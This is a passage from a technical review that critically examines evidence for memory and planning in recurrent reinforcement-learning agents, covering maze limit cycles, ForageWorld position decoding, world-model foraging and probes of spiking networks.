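The number of states measures the memory that affects actions, and the original hidden state may store much more. The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders are also incomplete, as their lower scores show. For example, the Breakout machine cleared the first board but then failed to press the button that continues the game, because the compression had reproduced such rare moments poorly. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, add that reducing a machine to its smallest form can merge states with different meanings, which makes it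 harder to understand. They instead start from the full machine and simplify it in ways that keep the policy's main decision points.

### Repeating a maze without clearing the memory

Loops like the one in Bowling also appear in policies that depend on what they observe. In 2026, Li and colleagues looked for such loops in agents that attempt the same task many times. One task was a maze on a 10 × 10 grid, in which the agent sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it learned on earlier attempts. The other tasks came from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels.

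The researchers compared simple recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba, a state-space model. They trained some policies with PPO and others with evolution strategies, which repeatedly make random changes to the weights and favour the changes that improve performance. In the mazes, they scored these changes by the length of the agent's final route, so finding a short route and repeating it improved the score.

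In a new maze or level, the trained agents usually explored for a few attempts and then repeated the same behaviour on each attempt. Their hidden states then traced a closed loop in plots of the leading principal components. A path can look closed in such a plot when it is not, so the researchers also measured the gap between the start and end of loops in the full hidden state and found that it was only about $10^{-5}$.

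### Measuring whether nearby states converge

To test whether the loops were attractors, Li and colleagues ran each agent twice from almost identical starting conditions. At each step they measured the separation $\delta_t$ between the two runs, including both the hidden state and the environment. They then calculated the finite-time Lyapunov indicator, the average logarithmic rate at which the separation changes:

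$$\lambda_{\text{FTLI}} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \ln\frac{\delta_{t+k+1}}{\delta_{t+k}}$$

The runs converge if the value is negative and diverge if it is positive. The sum simplifies to $\ln(\delta_{t+K}/\delta_t)$, so it depends only on the first and last separations. The researchers used a horizon of $K = 1{,}000$, at which a separation that shrinks to 1% of its original size gives an indicator of about −0.0046.

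The values for trained policies were mostly negative in all three cases the paper plots: a GRU in mazes, a GRU in the game Jumper, and Mamba in Jumper. Networks with random weights had positive values. This contrast may depend on how the researchers chose the random weights, since a network with sufficiently small weights contracts without training. In the odour-tracking agents, the eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix started within the range associated with contraction near a hidden state of zero, and training pushed some of them outside it.

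Li and colleagues also calculated the Jacobian at 50 points along one GRU agent's loop. They treated the hidden state as changing continuously, and all the eigenvalues had negative real parts, which implies convergence in continuous time. A network that updates in steps must meet a stricter condition to converge. For example, an eigenvalue of −2.5 in their calculation would multiply differences by −1.5 at each step, so they would grow. The paired runs are therefore better evidence of convergence.

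The researchers also added random noise to the hidden state. In the mazes and most of the games, the state soon returned to its loop. It took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where enemies or other fish keep moving and the agent has to react to them. The researchers suggest that these games give the agent a less regular sequence of observations.

### How repetition produces a loop

Li and colleagues attribute the loops to a repeating input acting on a contracting network. If an agent follows the same route on every attempt, its observations repeat with some period $T$. If each update multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most $c < 1$, a whole attempt multiplies it by at most $c^T$. By a standard theorem on contractions, the hidden state must then approach a single cycle of period $T$ from any starting point within the contracting region.

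A single leaky unit behaves the same way. Suppose $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + o_t$ and the input is 1 at every tenth step and 0 otherwise. The unit settles into the same cycle from any starting value, peaking at about 1.54 and falling to 0.59 before the next pulse. If we plot it against a second unit with a different decay rate, the two trace a closed loop. These units compute nothing about the future, so a stable loop is not evidence of planning.

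The researchers argue that the loops do not merely reflect the input. They recorded the observations from one repeated route and fed them to a trained network starting from 100,000 random hidden states. Many of the hidden states settled into loops, but most of these loops, which the paper calls ghost orbits, produced actions that would not have kept the agent on the route. Only a few produced the whole sequence of correct actions, and networks with random weights had none.

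This test shows that some loops can sustain themselves, because their actions produce the observations that drive them. The failure of the random networks is less informative, because independent guesses among four moves would have only about a one in $10^{12}$ chance of matching a 20-step route. A self-sustaining loop can also be a habit, as the Bowling policy's repeating sequence shows.

### How a contracting network can still remember

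Contraction makes a hidden state robust to noise but also erases memory. Suppose the network of the walker behind the boulder shrinks every difference between hidden states by 10% per step. If one walker saw berries and another saw a bare bush, and they observe the same things from then on, only 0.5% of the difference between their hidden states remains after 50 steps. A network that contracted this way everywhere would eventually lose the information.

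The networks that Sussillo and Barak studied avoid this either by having several attractors and contracting only around each of them, or by having a direction along which differences barely shrink. The one-unit network from the start of this section has a Lyapunov indicator of about −1.8 at each attractor, yet it keeps its bit indefinitely. We therefore can't infer from a negative indicator for tiny disturbances whether larger differences survive.

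The ghost orbits suggest that the maze agents have several attractors, since the same sequence of observations led to different loops from different starting states. However, the agent may never reach some of those random starting states by itself. The environment can also keep two agents on different routes, even if their networks contract under any fixed input, because an agent that takes the left passage on every attempt keeps seeing different walls from one that takes the right.

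### The match between loops and routes

Li and colleagues then compared the geometry of the loops with the agents' behaviour. They represented each route as a map with high values on the squares the agent visited and lower values nearby, and each loop as the average of its hidden states. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of one set of variables that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of another. The first ten correlations were all above 0.7.

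The distances between loops also correlated with the distances between routes, at 0.95 for Mamba in mazes, 0.85 for Mamba in Jumper and 0.75 for a GRU in Jumper. The researchers conclude that similar behaviours have neighbouring loops, which might help an agent adapt to a new task.

Simple position tracking could produce much of this match. Suppose the hidden state has one unit for each square of the maze, active only when the agent is on that square. The hidden state's average over a loop is then the share of time the agent spends on each square, which is close to the researchers' map of the route. Similar routes would have similar averages even if the network had no memory of earlier squares and no information about later ones.

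Their control doesn't rule this out. They generated random hidden states and adjusted them to produce the same actions as the trained agent, and the correlations collapsed after the first three. But these states contained no trace of the agent's observations, so an untrained recurrent network that received the same observations would be a better comparison.

The final experiment gives stronger evidence that the agent uses its memory. A GRU agent in a maze usually needed about 250 steps to settle on its best route, but only about 50 when the researchers started it with a hidden state taken from the loop for that route. It was equally fast when they kept only the directions of that hidden state most strongly correlated with behaviour and randomized the rest. When they randomized those directions and kept the rest, it again took about 250 steps.

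The transferred state therefore contained information that let the agent skip most of its exploration. This information could have been a sequence of moves, a memory of the goal's location, or a memory of which passages are blocked. A maze with two equally short routes would help distinguish these possibilities. If researchers transferred the hidden state for each route in turn and the agent followed the matching route each time, a memory of the goal alone could not explain the result.

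## Past and future position in the ForageWorld foraging agents

The maze agents in the previous section settled on one route and repeated it. An animal that lives on scattered food has to keep track of many places, most of them out of sight, while avoiding predators. Simmons-Edler and colleagues built ForageWorld, a simulation of this problem, and trained recurrent policies to survive in it. They predicted an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead from its hidden state, and concluded that planning had emerged from model-free training.

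### The arena, the reward and the network

ForageWorld is a modified version of Craftax, a game-like benchmark for reinforcement learning. Every episode takes place in a newly generated arena of 96 × 96 squares, and the agent starts at the centre. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 block of squares around it, about 1% of the arena. It also observes its health, food, water and energy levels, and the items it carries.

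The agent eats cows, which appear at fixed points and wander away from them. After the agent has eaten the cows in a patch, the patch takes a while to recover, so the agent has to feed elsewhere and come back later. Lakes supply unlimited water. Predators occasionally appear near the food patches and chase the agent when they can see it. Only sleep restores energy, and a sleeping agent cannot move. The agent dies when its health reaches zero, and the next episode begins in a different arena. Episodes could last up to 100,000 steps, but even very good agents usually died before then.

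The reward at each step depends on four levels:

$$R = 0.1\,\big(1 + \operatorname{sign}(\text{health}-5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{food}-5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{drink}-5) + \operatorname{sign}(\text{energy}-5)\big)$$

The agent therefore receives 0.5 per step while all four levels are above 5, about half their maximum. It receives 0.3 if one of them has fallen below 5, and 0.1 if two have. The researchers write that the reward is positive only when all four levels are above the threshold, but their formula also gives these smaller positive rewards. The formula does not reward exploring, finding a new patch or knowing the way back to an old one.

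The policy is a single-layer GRU with 512 units, trained with PPO for 3 billion steps. The discount factor was 0.99, so the effective horizon was 100 steps. That is roughly the time between meals, since trained agents ate about once every 95 steps.

Besides action probabilities and a value estimate, the standard agent outputs an estimate $\hat{p}_t$ of its own position relative to its starting point. An auxiliary loss penalizes the squared distance between this estimate and the true position $p_t$:

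$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2\big]$$

The standard agent's hidden state contains its present position because the researchers trained it to. The simulator supplies $p_t$ for the loss during training, but the agent never observes it. To keep the loss small, the network has to add up its own movements from the start of the episode, a process biologists call path integration. The researchers tried several weights for this loss and picked 0.025, partly because of how well the network then encoded position.

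### Exploring first and returning later

At the start of an episode, the trained agents walked in loops that began and ended near the centre. The loops went in new directions and reached further and further out, until the agents had covered much of the arena. After that, they mostly walked straight between known patches, with occasional detours into unexplored areas. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare the early loops with the search paths of ants and bees, though they base this on how a few example paths look.

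The return trips are good behavioural evidence of memory. *ForageWorld* (Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster on the same project, reports that agents travelled directly between patches they could not see, including some that had been out of view for hundreds of steps.

This strategy appeared late in training and quite suddenly. Early on, the agents stayed near the starting point for long periods, which the researchers call a "fishing" strategy. After about 20,000 rounds of PPO, a little under half of the total, they began to travel much further, made more tools and traded off food against water more effectively. The standard settings start pruning, the removal of small weights, at step 20,000, which may explain some of the abruptness in the pruned agents.

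Agents with a feedforward network in place of the GRU got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Survival in ForageWorld therefore depends on earlier observations, but we can't tell from this result how old they have to be. A few steps of memory might be enough to escape a small loop. Limiting the agents' memory to different lengths, as in the study of blind navigation, would show how much history they use. A GRU with 64 units also did much worse than one with 512.

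### Which patches the agents returned to

The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 records from five agents to find out what guided the return trips. Each record describes a patch's history and whether the agent chose to return to it. The researchers placed the moment of choice 50 steps before the agent ate in a patch. The regression included a separate constant for each agent.

| Property of the patch | Coefficient | p-value | Change in odds per unit |
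|---|---|---|---|
| Time since last visit ("recency") | −0.598 | < 0.001 | −45% |
| Cows seen there | 0.531 | < 0.001 | +70% |
| Error in the agent's position estimate there ("uncertainty") | 0.095 | < 0.001 | +10% |
| Predator encounters | −0.093 | 0.001 | −9% |
| Earlier eating | −0.080 | 0.008 | −8% |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | 0.032 | −6% |
| Earlier drinking | 0.007 | 0.809 | +1% |

The last column converts each coefficient $c$ into a change in the odds of a return, $e^c - 1$. The standard errors are all about 0.03, which suggests that the researchers scaled the properties so that one unit is one standard deviation. They interpret the negative coefficient for recency as a preference for recently visited patches, so the variable presumably counts the time since the last visit.

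Two properties have the largest effects, and predators have a small one. If an agent would otherwise return to a patch half the time, an increase of one standard deviation in predator encounters lowers that rate to about 48%, while the same increase in cows raises it to 63%.

The model as a whole explains little of what the agents did. Its pseudo-R², which measures how much the properties improve the fit, is 0.12. The reported log-likelihood of −5,019 means it gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of $e^{-5019/7978} \approx 0.53$, compared with 0.50 for a coin toss. The pseudo-R² also implies that the agents had chosen the patch in almost exactly half of the records. The researchers call all 7,978 records decisions, but if they paired each chosen patch with one the agent passed over, there were closer to 4,000 separate choices.

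In the caption of the main figure, the researchers describe a mild preference for returning to patches where the agent had stayed longer, but the coefficient in the table is −0.0635, which means a longer stay made a return slightly less likely. The effect may also be noise. The p-values were calculated as if the records were independent, but many come from the same agent in the same arena, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

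A more basic problem is that a patch counts as chosen only if the agent ate there. An agent that wandered at random and ate whenever it met a cow would eat most often in patches with many cows and less often where predators tended to interrupt it. The regression would then show that the agent preferred patches with many cows and avoided patches with predators, even if it had no memory of any patch.

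Recency is also confounded with distance, because an agent that has recently left a patch is usually still close to it. An agent can walk at most 50 squares in the 50 steps before a meal, so it can only eat in patches within that range. Simmons-Edler and colleagues name proximity among the factors behind return visits, and Badman and colleagues list distance among the patch features they analyze, but the published regression has no distance term. The recency coefficient, the largest in the table, may therefore partly reflect distance.

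The effect of "uncertainty" is also hard to interpret. The agent outputs an estimate of its position without a measure of confidence, and it has no access to its true position, so it cannot compute the error. If it did favour patches where its estimates had been poor, it must have been responding to something associated with large errors, such as distance from the start. In an April 2026 account of the work, Simmons-Edler and colleagues report this preference only for some runs.

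### Evidence about predators

The paper's other evidence on threats is also behavioural. The agents typically slept in corners, where they had less contact with predators. When the researchers removed the agents' ability to hurt predators, the agents moved in much the same way and survived about as long, so they had mainly learned to evade predators.

The researchers also sorted each agent's movement into short-, medium- and long-range phases, based on its step sizes and turns over seven-step windows. Medium-range movement often coincided with predators, and short-range movement with eating. We would expect both patterns from an agent that runs from predators it can see and stops where there is food. Sleeping in corners could be a habit stored in the weights, since corners are safer in every arena.

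None of these results requires the hidden state to represent a predator before it appears. The researchers recorded the distance to the nearest predator and the nearest cow at every step, but report no decoder for either. In *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, a thesis from the same project, Berg (2025) found signs that an extra module of grid-like units encoded the distance to predators. Such an encoding would describe a present threat, which the agent can often see. The experiment in the next section probes for future threats directly.

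### Decoding where the agent was and will be

For position, the researchers fitted one ridge decoder for each offset and agent, using the 75/25 split within episodes described earlier. They pooled episodes from many arenas and varied the number of arenas to make sure the decoder did not depend on any one arena's layout.

The decoders predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point with less error than the baseline up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. They became more accurate during training. The same decoder worked in arenas with different layouts, so the researchers suggest that the agents have a stable sense of direction, like an insect with a compass.

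These results establish one kind of memory. The agent cannot see its coordinates, so a hidden state that contains them long after the start must have accumulated information about the agent's movements. The network learned to do this through training with the position loss, but it can also do it in arenas the agent has never encountered.

Decoding was somewhat more accurate in networks from which the researchers had pruned about 90% of the weights. Pruning barely changed the agents' performance. Berg, whose agent used an LSTM, found that a small subset of units carried most of the spatial information in pruned agents trained with the position loss.

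### What the present position already predicts

Comparison with the baseline cannot show whether the hidden state contains information about future position beyond what the present position implies. The researchers describe the baseline as the agent's average displacement. If they mean the typical (root-mean-square) distance that the agent covers in $k$ steps, then a decoder beats the baseline when it is more accurate than predicting that the agent will stay at its current position.

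This baseline is harder to beat than guessing the agent's average position, but a decoder that knows only the present position can still beat it. For the agent that drifts 1% of the way back to the centre at each step, such a decoder would have an error 10% below the baseline at 50 steps and 17% below it at 100. Foraging agents also tend to come back, because the arena has edges and they sometimes return to the starting point.

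The researchers describe the decoder's target as displacement from the present position in their methods, but as position relative to the start in their results. In the earlier example, $R^2$ followed opposite trends for these two targets. But a decoder with exact information about the present position has the same advantage over the no-movement baseline with either target.

Slow movement would also produce a similar decoding range for past and future positions. Decoding where a ForageWorld agent was 50 steps ago is therefore only weak evidence that the agent stores its route. By contrast, decoders for the blind navigation agent did much better on past positions than on future ones.

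Simmons-Edler and colleagues also compared the weights of the decoders for past and future positions. At 20 steps the two relied on many of the same units, and at 50 steps they overlapped less, especially in pruned networks. This might look like a division of the hidden state into a memory and a plan, but a network that stores only its present position and velocity can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent walks in a straight line at velocity $v$, and two of its units have the values

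$$a = x + 50v, \qquad b = x - 50v$$

where $x$ is the present position. The positions 20 steps ahead and 20 steps back are then

$$x + 20v = 0.7a + 0.3b, \qquad x - 20v = 0.3a + 0.7b$$

so both decoders use both units. At 50 steps, the future position is exactly $a$ and the past position is exactly $b$, and the decoders have no units in common. Yet the two units together contain nothing except where the agent is and how fast it is moving.

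The researchers also trained decoders to predict position in egocentric coordinates, which describe places relative to the agent. These decoders did no better than chance. This is some evidence against the hidden state containing a plan. If the hidden state specified that the agent would go ten squares ahead and then turn left, a decoder should be able to predict where the agent would end up relative to its current position.

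This result doesn't rule out a plan, because the hidden state might represent upcoming moves in compass directions. Converting "ten squares north" into "ten squares to my left" requires multiplying the movement by terms that depend on the agent's heading, which a linear decoder cannot do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for coordinates centred on the starting point, and suggest that this might help explain why the agents keep returning there.

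At every step, the researchers logged the agent's position, its levels of food, water and energy, and its distance to the nearest cow and predator. These variables could have served as the present state in the conditional test described earlier. The paper reports no decoder that receives the true present position, so the gain from the hidden state is unknown. A complete baseline would have been harder to build, because the researchers could not log the exact locations of all the trees, rocks and lakes.

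### Training without the position loss

When Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained agents without the position loss, which trains the network to report its present position, their decoders could not predict past or future position better than chance. Reward alone had not led the network to store its position in a form that a linear decoder could read, as the researchers also conclude. This result also affects their claim about planning, because the ability to decode future positions in the standard agents depended on the position loss and did not emerge from reward.

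The agents without the loss may still plan, even though decoding drops to chance. An agent could represent a patch as "20 squares north of me" without knowing its own coordinates, and it could even store a series of moves towards the patch. A decoder for position relative to the starting point would miss this, because the same moves lead to different places depending on where the agent is when it makes them.

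Removing the loss changed the agents' behaviour less than their hidden states. According to the paper, it had little effect on the observed movement patterns and reduced performance in large arenas but not in small ones. Other accounts from the same group describe a bigger difference. Badman and colleagues report that agents trained with the loss explored more of the arena, and Berg reports that they travelled further from their starting point and performed markedly better.

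The poorer performance in large arenas is the best evidence that the standard agents use the position they store. An agent in a small arena soon comes across something it has seen before, but one in a large arena may have to cross a long stretch of unfamiliar ground to reach a known patch, and knowing its own coordinates would help it do so. The researchers attribute the drop in performance to the missing position information. That is plausible, but an auxiliary loss can also help training in other ways, such as by giving the recurrent layer a clear error signal at every step, even when the reward hardly changes.

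Researchers could test this directly by altering the hidden state of a trained agent on its way to a patch it cannot see, so that the decoded position moves ten squares east. If the agent navigates by its stored position, it should end up ten squares too far west. To test for a plan, they would have to change the decoded future position but not the present one, and then see whether the agent went to the new place. Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not alter the hidden state in either way.

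### The researchers' case for planning

Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2026) call the decoding of future positions "a strong indicator of planning". They find it striking because the network was not trained to plan or to predict future states of the environment. The position loss indeed concerns only the present position, but a decoder can predict many later positions from the present one alone.

The researchers also argue that ForageWorld differs from the tasks in earlier studies of emergent planning, which required agents to plan. An agent in ForageWorld can survive by remembering where food is and walking towards it, and they believe their agents planned because it was "advantageous, rather than required". If so, planning might be common in agents whose tasks don't require it. However, an agent's success in such a task is also less likely to depend on a plan, so the claim that the agents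 plan needs stronger evidence from the hidden state than it would in a puzzle such as Sokoban.

The researchers acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly show whether an agent is planning, because an agent walking towards food might be following a planned route, deciding at each step from memory, or applying a simple rule. They therefore rely on the decoder, but a decoder could succeed in all three cases.

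The ForageWorld paper suggests that planning may come in degrees, and that simple forms of it may occur alongside other computations. Under a broad definition, any internal state that predicts where the agent is going might count as planning. But without a present-state baseline or an intervention, the results show only that hidden states correlate with later positions, which is the weakest of the four grades of future-directed content.

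Some of the group's statements go beyond the published analyses. According to the 2026 account, agents plan return visits up to hundreds of steps ahead, but the decoders reach at most 100 steps ahead and the regression on patch choices covers only 50. Hundreds of steps fits the evidence on memory better, since agents returned to patches they had not seen for that long.

An earlier claim from the same group comes closer to a test of planning. In the conference abstract *Neural mechanisms of planning and memory in dynamic foraging agents*, Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) report that they could decode planning from the hidden state when an agent had depleted one patch and was deciding which to visit next. The agent's position at that moment is the same whichever patch it will choose, so a decoder that could predict the choice at once would be using information that the position does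 not supply.

The 2025 paper does not report this result in detail, and the abstract gives no accuracy or baseline. Even high accuracy might not show that the agent had chosen a destination, because a decoder could also predict the choice from a memory of which patches were full of cows. If the decoder still beat a baseline given the history of every patch, the hidden state would probably contain a chosen destination, though the agent might not have worked out a route to it.

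### Foraging with a learned world model

*World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that good foraging requires a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how an agent's observations and rewards will change as it acts.

Their task has two patches. While the agent stays in a patch, its reward on the $n$-th step is $30e^{-0.01n}$, so the patch slowly runs down. The agent earns nothing while it walks to the other patch, which is 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares away. The researchers judged their agents by the marginal value theorem, a result from ecology about when a forager should move on. It recommends leaving when the current yield has dropped to the average yield for the whole trip, including the time spent walking. For this task, the best length of stay is

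$$n^* = \arg\max_n \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 30\,e^{-0.01i}}{d + n}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the patches. This gives about 24 steps when the patches are 3 squares apart and about 40 when they are 9 apart, because a longer walk makes it worth taking more from each patch.

DreamerV2, which learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps, was compared with two model-free agents with recurrent memory, one trained with PPO and the other with R2D2. DreamerV2 stayed in the patches for close to the recommended time, though usually slightly too long, and took direct paths between them. The PPO agent stayed far too long and wandered. Its average stay was longest when the patches were closest together, which is when it should have left soonest. The R2D2 agent did not learn the task.

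Fonseca and colleagues conclude that efficient foraging comes from the ability to anticipate, not from the pursuit of reward alone. But they trained each algorithm only three times and did not tune the settings. Each agent trained for 1.5 million steps, whereas the ForageWorld agents trained for 2,000 times as long. Algorithms with a world model often learn from less experience because they can practise on imagined sequences, so the PPO agent may have needed more training. DreamerV2 and PPO also differ in other ways, such as their network design and use of stored experience, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences from that of the world model.

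Leaving a patch at the right time doesn't require looking ahead, either. In this task, a patch darkens as its yield falls, so an agent could follow the theorem by leaving once the patch reached a certain shade. The right shade depends on the distance to the other patch, but the agent could learn a suitable threshold for each of the four layouts during training. The researchers tested the agents on the same layouts they used in training.

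The world model contains information about the future because its training objective requires it. Fonseca and colleagues ran it forward for 50 steps from a single observation and turned its predictions into images, in which the patch darkened as it would in the real task. They interpret these sequences as plans. However, DreamerV2 uses imagined sequences to train its policy. When it acts, it chooses each move from its current state without running the model forward. The researchers did not test whether changing a prediction would change when the agent left the patch.

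The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Simmons-Edler and colleagues showed that a model-free agent can learn to explore a large arena and return to food it has seen, but they did not measure how close its choices were to optimal. Fonseca and colleagues measured this in a much simpler task, after far less training. A direct comparison would require training both kinds of agent in ForageWorld until each stopped improving. The marginal value theorem would be the wrong standard there because it assumes that a forager maximizes its rate of intake, and a ForageWorld agent gains no extra reward from food once its level is above 5.

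## Predicting food, threats and low energy in a small foraging task

Simmons-Edler and colleagues based their evidence about predators on behaviour, such as which patches an agent returned to. A single-author preprint from August 2026 instead probes agents' internal states for food and threats up to five steps ahead. The probes beat chance by only small margins. Much of what they found may not be anticipation, because the agents could observe a threat cue and their own energy, and received an engineered memory of past cues.

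### The grid and the agents

Each episode takes place on a 7 × 7 grid with three resources and three threats, and lasts at most 40 steps. On each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, stays still, or tries to consume a resource, which works only if the agent is touching one.

The agent observes seven numbers, which cover a resource cue, a threat cue, its energy level, the fraction of the episode that has passed and a contact sensor. Each cue presumably takes two numbers, one for each axis of the grid, and so gives a direction.

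The author tested the agents in ten versions of this environment. An episode counts as a success if the agent completes the task, is hit by threats fewer than three times and wastes few of its attempts to consume.

| Version | Change to the observations | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.981 |
| Resource and threat dropout | Each cue missing on half of eligible steps | 0.722 |
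| Resource dropout | Resource cue missing on half of eligible steps | 0.702 |
| Delayed contact | Contact signal arrives two steps late | 0.405 |
| Severe partial observability | Cues severely degraded | 0.309 |
| No contact sensor | Contact signal removed | 0.264 |
| Combined stress, contact observable | Several problems at once | 0.122 |
| Resource dropout, no contact sensor | Both changes together | 0.109 |
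| Combined stress, partial | Several problems at once, with less information | 0.034 |
| Combined stress, no contact sensor | Several problems at once, no contact signal | 0 |

One of the trained agents was a GRU, and the others were spiking networks. Each unit in a spiking network accumulates input in its membrane state and emits a pulse when that state crosses a threshold. The membrane state carries over from step to step, so it can hold memories much as $h_t$ does. The spiking agents also had built-in mechanisms that adjusted their activity according to energy. The author calls these mechanisms allostatic, after the biological term for regulating the body ahead of its needs.

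The author trained 20 networks of each kind and tested each one on 1,000 episodes per version. The GRU did best overall in the harder versions. A simple hand-written rule beat every trained agent in the version with combined stress and observable contact.

### Memory supplied with the input

All the trained agents also received traces, which are extra inputs that a fixed rule computes outside the network:

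$$z_t = f_{\text{trace}}(o_t, z_{t-1}), \qquad \text{input}_t = (o_t, z_t)$$

The rule lets the influence of past cues decay exponentially. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, analyse the simplest rule of this kind:

$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,o_t$$

The decay is the same as in a gated unit with a constant gate, except that the network does not have to learn it.

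Eberhard and colleagues also showed that traces can replace a recurrent network. They used PPO to train a policy on a T-maze, giving it the current observation and one trace with $\lambda = (k-1)/k$, where $k$ is the length of the corridor. With this $\lambda$, the first observation still has about 37% of its original weight at the junction of a long corridor. When the task required a long memory, this policy did better than one that received the last $k$ observations in full.

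A probe that decodes a past cue from the GRU's hidden state may therefore be detecting only a copy of the GRU's latest input. To show that the network itself retains past information, an experiment would need to compare the hidden state with the observation and the trace together.

### Which signals the author counts as internal

For the GRU, the author recorded summaries of the hidden state, the inputs with their traces, and outputs such as the action probabilities. For the spiking agents, the recordings included membrane states, pulses, the currents between units and the variables that regulate energy. The author excluded rewards, outcome labels and the number of resources eaten, because a probe could read the answer directly from them.

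The next table gives the average ROC-AUC across agents for two targets: whether the episode will succeed, predicted from activity early in it, and whether the agent's energy is low now. The "core dynamics" group is closest to the hidden state as defined at the start, because it leaves out the traces and the outputs.

| Features given to the probe | Later success | Low energy now |
|---|---|---|
| Traces only | 0.841 | 0.798 |
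| Outputs only | 0.791 | 0.682 |
| All internal features | 0.768 | 0.957 |
| Internal dynamics | 0.760 | 0.952 |
| Internal dynamics, energy terms removed | 0.755 | 0.927 |
| Energy-regulating variables | 0.758 | 0.934 |
| Observations only | 0.757 | 1.000 |
| Observations, energy removed | 0.691 | 0.663 |
| Core dynamics | 0.660 | 0.916 |
| Core dynamics, energy terms removed | 0.628 | 0.886 |

### Success predicted from early activity

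Among individual agents, the default spiking network's early internal dynamics best predicted later success, with an ROC-AUC of 0.802 against 0.498 for shuffled labels. The GRU was the better forager, but its score was lower, at 0.715 against 0.503 for shuffled labels. Predictions for all five probed agents were clearly better than with shuffled labels, so the recordings contain information about how an episode will end.

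Averaged across agents, the observations scored 0.757, only 0.003 below the internal dynamics and well above the core dynamics. The traces scored higher than any other group. An observer could therefore have predicted success from the agents' inputs about as well as from the networks' internal dynamics.

Differences in difficulty could produce most of this score. Suppose half the episodes come from easier versions, where agents succeed 70% of the time, and half from harder versions, where they succeed 10% of the time. A probe that could only tell the two groups apart would have an ROC-AUC of about 0.81. Telling them apart would be easy, because in several versions the contact sensor always reads zero. Layouts within a version also differ, and an agent that starts next to the resources and far from the threats will probably succeed whether or not it anticipates anything.

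Shuffling labels across all episodes doesn't address this problem, because it also destroys the link between difficulty and success. A stricter control would shuffle labels only among episodes with the same version and layout. The preprint mentions tests on held-out versions, but its tables don't include scores for them.

Early activity can also reflect the agent's past progress. The author left out the number of resources eaten, but energy and elapsed time together indicate it well. An agent that has already eaten two resources is more likely to finish, and a probe could predict this from a record of the past.

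The author tested each probe on networks that had not contributed to its training data. This prevents the probe from memorizing a particular network, but it may understate what the hidden states contain. The 17th unit in one trained network has no relation to the 17th unit in another, so weights fitted to some networks may be useless for the rest. Traces, observations and action probabilities mean the same thing in every network, which may partly explain why they scored higher than the core dynamics. Summaries such as a network's average activation would transfer better than single units, though they lose detail.

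The probes probably also overfitted, since the recordings had 1,431 internal features. Compressing these to a few principal components raised one spiking agent's score from 0.740 to 0.813. Small differences between the groups in the table are therefore hard to interpret.

### Food and threats in the next five steps

The author then probed for particular events, labeling each of 825,000 sampled moments by whether the agent would touch a resource, consume one or hit a threat within the next five steps. The sample gave equal weight to each trained network, version and experimental condition.

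| Target | Share of moments | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Contact within five steps | 49% | 0.602 |
| Successful consumption within five steps | 39% | 0.648 |
| Threat hit within five steps | 26% | 0.577 |
| Low energy now | 10% | 0.914 |

Probes for the agent's present situation did much better than probes for future events. In a separate analysis, the present-situation probes reached 0.984 for whether the agent had an opportunity for contact, 0.845 for whether it was in a threatening situation and 0.830 for whether it was approaching a resource.

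Information about the present could explain the small gains over chance. On a 7 × 7 grid, two squares chosen at random are on average 4.6 moves apart, so five steps are often enough to reach something the cues already point to. Memory of what the agent has eaten would also help prediction, because an agent that has eaten all three resources cannot touch another.

The preprint reports observation-only probes for later success and for low energy, but not for the three future events. Hewitt and colleagues' conditional test would fill this gap if the baseline included both the observation and the traces. A second baseline, with the true positions of the agent, resources and threats, would show how well the present state alone predicts these events.

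### Why a weak score is hard to interpret

A low score might mean that the agents hardly anticipate these events, or that the events are hard for anyone to predict. The cues drop out at random, and an agent that draws its actions from a probability distribution adds more randomness. Suppose the true chance of a threat hit within five steps is 31% at half of all moments and 20% at the other half. Even a predictor that output these exact chances would have an ROC-AUC of only about 0.57, roughly what the author's probe achieved.

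Successful avoidance also makes threat hits harder to predict. Suppose a network detects an approaching collision at 100 moments and the agent turns away at 80. Only 20 hits follow, a lower rate than the 26% across all sampled moments. The hidden state would contain an accurate warning, but a probe trained to predict hits would associate that warning with a below-average chance of a hit. This may be why threat hits had the lowest score and successful consumption, which the agents try to bring about, had the highest.

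Researchers could separate these explanations by saving the full state of the simulator and the agent, then running both forward many times with new random draws. The share of runs that end in a hit estimates the true chance of a hit, and no probe could be more accurate than a predictor that used this chance. If that predictor's accuracy were 0.58, the probe would have found almost all the predictive information. If it were 0.90, either the agent anticipated little or the probe missed what the agent had represented. To detect warnings that lead to avoidance, the researchers could also force the agent to keep moving in its current direction and record whether it hits a threat.

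The author concludes that the agents represent broad situations, such as running low on energy or drifting towards failure, more strongly than exact future events. The scores are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it. Success may be easier to predict than a threat hit simply because the versions differ so much in difficulty.

### Low energy after removing the energy features

Low energy here means that internal energy is currently below 8.0. The observation includes the energy level, so a probe given the observation scores perfectly. With the features that explicitly describe energy removed, probes still scored 0.927 on the internal dynamics and 0.886 on the core dynamics.

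This control shows that information about energy is spread through the networks' activity, but not that the networks remembered their energy or inferred it from other evidence. The author removed the features only from the probe's input, so the agents still received the energy level at every step and their hidden units could respond to it directly.

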